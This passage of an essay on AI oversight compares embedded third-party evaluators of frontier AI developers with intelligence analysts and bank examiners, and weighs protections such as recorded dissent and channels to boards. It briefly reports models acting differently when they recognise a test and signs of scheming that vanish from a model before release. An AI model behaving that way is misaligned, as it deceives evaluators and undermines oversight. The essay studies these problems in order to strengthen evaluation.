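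Finally, the evidence is uncertain, so a recipient can present an override as a difference of judgment. George Carver did this when he attached a dismissive note to the warning before Tet, and he may have believed what he wrote. METR's three widely different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have let a developer choose among them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that banking and nuclear power have widely agreed measures of risk and that frontier AI has none. Outsiders therefore can't tell an honest override from a dishonest one unless the developer has recorded its reasons.

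### Where they differ

Most intelligence analysts work for the state they advise, and Sam Adams had to smuggle papers out of the CIA to continue his argument. AI evaluators are employed outside the companies they evaluate and can publish under their own names, which makes their findings harder to suppress. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November 2026, while its staff had desks at the company. An evaluator whose contract requires approval before publication has much less of this advantage. An evaluator that stops working with a company also loses the chance to see its next model.

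A second team can repeat an AI test by attacking the same model with the same method, but nobody can rerun October 1973 to find out whether a better-informed general would have mobilised. A developer that dismisses a finding therefore risks having someone else confirm it. That risk is high if the model's weights are public, but low if only the developer's staff can use the model, because the developer then decides whether anyone else may repeat the test.

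The developer can also change the model after the test, whereas a president who received intelligence on the Viet Cong had no such control over them. Changing the model may fix the problem, but it also makes a finding easier to set aside, because the developer can always answer that the evaluator tested an old version. Training can also hide a problem without fixing it. *Embedded Assessments* describes how signs of scheming may increase during training and then disappear before the model is released. It recommends letting evaluators test versions saved throughout training. They could then judge whether the developer had removed the behaviour or only the evidence of it.

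Intelligence targets try to deceive analysts, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The paper cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's rate of explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. Such a change in behaviour would weaken findings of both good and bad behaviour, since a developer can dismiss bad behaviour as a reaction to an artificial test or cite good behaviour that would not last outside one. Retesting helps less here, because a second team using a similar test may get the same misleading result.

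An AI developer owns the model being evaluated and, before release, is the source of all evidence about it. By contrast, a government's rivals, its allies and journalists also study foreign armies, and some of them will contradict an official claim. AI evaluation therefore most resembles the intelligence cases in which analysts were in effect assessing their own government's work. The count of Viet Cong measured whether the American strategy was succeeding, and the 2025 damage assessment measured whether the strikes on Iran had succeeded. In both cases, the officials who received the bad news were also responsible for the actions being assessed, as a developer is responsible for its model.

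A company decides whether to release a model, but the risks fall largely on the public. Voters can punish a government, and freedom-of-information requests can expose its intelligence assessments, as one did with the 2025 assessment of Tren de Aragua. Such requests do not cover a company's own files, so an AI finding is easier to keep secret. Courts can sometimes force disclosure later. *Embedded Assessments* notes that a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court might also order the disclosure of an evaluator's private report, though probably after the harm that led to the lawsuit.

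Legislatures oversee intelligence agencies by law, while an evaluator's standing usually rests on a contract that the developer can decline to renew. The developer can also rewrite the safety rules that the evaluator checks, and the evaluator can't report a breach of a commitment that has been removed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current scaling policy dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Legislators can ask evaluators for evidence, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on AI agent incidents in September 2026. But no committee has a standing duty to read evaluators' findings.

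### Buried dissent, negotiated wording and removal

In AI evaluation, a dissent would be buried if a developer's leaders read an evaluator's objection while the public heard only a reassuring conclusion. OpenAI came close to this when it received the full outside report on its internal monitoring and the public got only a summary that OpenAI could redact, though the summary did disclose that the monitoring had gaps. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying the early Opus 4 snapshot. There is no public evidence that a developer has claimed outsiders cleared a model when they had privately objected. Such a case is possible, since a confidentiality agreement might prevent the evaluator from revealing it, but this is conjecture.

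There is better evidence of negotiated wording. The Hugging Face investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. METR's report on four developers leaves out some supporting context without publicly marking each cut, although METR did not consider the cuts important to its conclusions. Neither case shows an evaluator endorsing a conclusion it didn't believe, which is what the CIA's specialists thought their agency had done in 1967.

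The closer parallel is in the choice of questions. MACV and the CIA agreed on a total by leaving the militia out of it, and OpenAI left its own failure to stop the agents out of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI set that limit openly and in advance, so it isn't evidence of a secret bargain, but it still determined what the public could learn. *Embedded Assessments* also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the evaluator could disclose that a review had taken place. A developer could threaten to use that right in order to bargain over every paragraph. This is also conjecture, since no public case shows a developer doing so.

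The nearest match to the removal of personnel is OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers in October 2026, the motive for which is disputed. Even on the researchers' account, the parallel with Collins and Langan-Riekhof is inexact. The two American officials had led the work on an assessment, while Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak were insiders who helped outsiders with theirs, so losing them was more like an agency losing its sources. Dropping an evaluator because of its report would be the equivalent of removing the author. No documented case exists, and METR gained access after criticising Anthropic. However, a developer could let a contract expire without giving a reason, so outsiders would struggle to recognise a case if one occurred.

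### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei citing supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent. The company repeated the comparison in October. As the French technology site Clubic summarised it, a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect.

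The comparison with bank examiners explains well why evaluators should work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Bank examiners narrow a similar gap at banks, but they also have powers that Anthropic has not given to anyone.

| | Examiners at the largest US banks | METR at Anthropic |
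|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Federal law | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Access to information | Almost any document, internal meetings, and staff, whom they can question under oath | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions |
| Staff | 15 to 20 from the Federal Reserve for each of the eight largest bank groups in 2014, besides other agencies' examiners | Six |
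| If the company ignores a finding | Their agencies can issue binding orders, impose fines and remove executives | METR can publish |
| Publication | Mostly confidential | Allowed, with narrow redactions |
| Funding | Usually fees that banks must pay | Donors, plus free use of AI models |

Critics have focused on staffing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigators probably had a similar problem, since they had to hand much of their reading to unreliable AI agents. But six evaluators are not obviously too few by the standards of bank supervision, because the largest banks employ far more people than Anthropic does. Anthropic could also solve this problem by admitting more evaluators, if METR could find the staff.

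The lack of legal authority is more serious. *Dedicated continuous supervision* explains that bank examiners' right to demand information is backed by their discretion over penalties. A bank that answers evasively can expect a deeper investigation and perhaps a sanction, so it has a reason to cooperate with even a polite request. Without such powers, the essay says, supervisors would become "mere well-informed spectators". Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should supervise AI developers in this way, but only where no other form of regulation would work, because supervision gives officials great power with limited accountability. Supporters of the bank model are therefore asking for one of the more intrusive kinds of regulation, and Anthropic's arrangement includes only its least intrusive part.

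Gyges goes further and calls METR's independence inadequate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the money was always meant for METR. These ties are a good reason for METR to keep its embedded staff away from friends at the company, but they do not show that it softens its findings, and its published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against that. Gyges is right that METR cannot check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank, since Anthropic can end the arrangement.

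METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can tell the public what it finds. Examiners keep most of their work confidential to encourage banks to be candid, so the public relies on them to act. Sometimes they fail to, as with Credit Suisse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares today's AI oversight to bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when discovering a risk did not ensure that anyone would act on it. Mehta also distinguishes reviewing firms one at a time from managing risks that build up across an industry.

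Bank regulators have also had to deal with examiners who grow too close to the banks. For one year after leaving the regulator, some senior examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. Wills's list of remedies includes rotating supervisors at least every five years, having other organisations review their work, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. METR's report on four developers resembled the last of these, although it avoided obvious comparisons between the developers. Anthropic's terms make outside review harder. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what it is doing. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues best placed to notice if the team starts to adopt Anthropic's way of thinking.

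Giving evaluators the powers of bank examiners would probably mean making them government employees or putting them under a government agency. They would gain the authority they lack now, but what happened to Collins and Langan-Riekhof could also happen to them. A president who wanted an American developer to stay ahead of China could put pressure on an AI examiner as easily as on an intelligence analyst. Evaluators with these powers would therefore need some of the protections that intelligence agencies have tried to give their analysts.

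### Which protections could transfer

Recorded dissent would transfer most easily, because a contract can create it. The developer would print the evaluator's objection verbatim in the system card or risk report published at release. *Embedded Assessments* recommends something similar after the event: evaluators list the recommendations a developer has not yet addressed, and the developer gives reasons for those it declines. The right to dissent would have to belong to the evaluator. In American intelligence it belongs to the agencies, and it did not help the CIA's specialists in 1967. The evaluator should also give its first draft to someone outside the negotiation, such as the developer's board, before the developer comments on it. Later readers could then see whether the comments had corrected mistakes or softened the conclusion.

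A recorded dissent does not stop a release. The developer can also leave it out of its advertising, as President George W. Bush left the dispute over the aluminium tubes out of his speeches in 2002. But customers and reporters could quote the dissent on the day of the launch, and the developer could not later say that nobody had warned it.

A second channel to an overseer would partly carry over to AI evaluation. Developers could agree today that evaluators may take a serious concern directly to the board. METR's account of its 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes no such procedure. METR did not need one for one of the flaws, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, but a company that quickly repairs an easy fault may respond differently when the repair would delay a launch. A board is also part of the company and shares its interest in the release. A channel to a government would be more independent.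 *Embedded Assessments* recommends one for the gravest unresolved cases, but acknowledges that it may be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary. Even if a contract allowed an evaluator to write to an official, the official would not have to respond unless a law required it.

The channel must also bypass the people whose decision is in dispute. American intelligence employees gained a legal route to Congress in 1998, but it ran through the inspector general and then the agency's head. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found urgent and credible. If an AI evaluator's warning can reach the board only through the chief executive, the chief executive could withhold it in the same way.

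Protection from dismissal is the hardest to transfer. Protecting a developer's own employees is fairly simple, since a company or a legislature could forbid punishing staff for giving evaluators information within the agreed scope. Evaluators' staff already have some protection because the developer doesn't employ them, although it may be able to keep an individual off the team. The evaluating organisation has only a contract, which could set a long fixed term, require notice and a written reason for ending it early, and let the evaluator publish a final statement if the developer ended it early. These terms would make it more embarrassing to remove a critic, but they would not oblige a developer to renew the contract or sign another.

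A contract between an AI developer and an evaluator cannot reproduce two of the strongest safeguards in intelligence analysis. The first is a legislature with the legal power to demand the full record. In the Iraq case, the legislature eventually established who had disagreed and why. The second is evidence that the recipient of the analysis does not control. The Department of Energy could challenge the CIA about the aluminum tubes because it had its own centrifuge engineers and the government let them examine the same facts. A second AI evaluator can be just as expert, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law gives it the right to.
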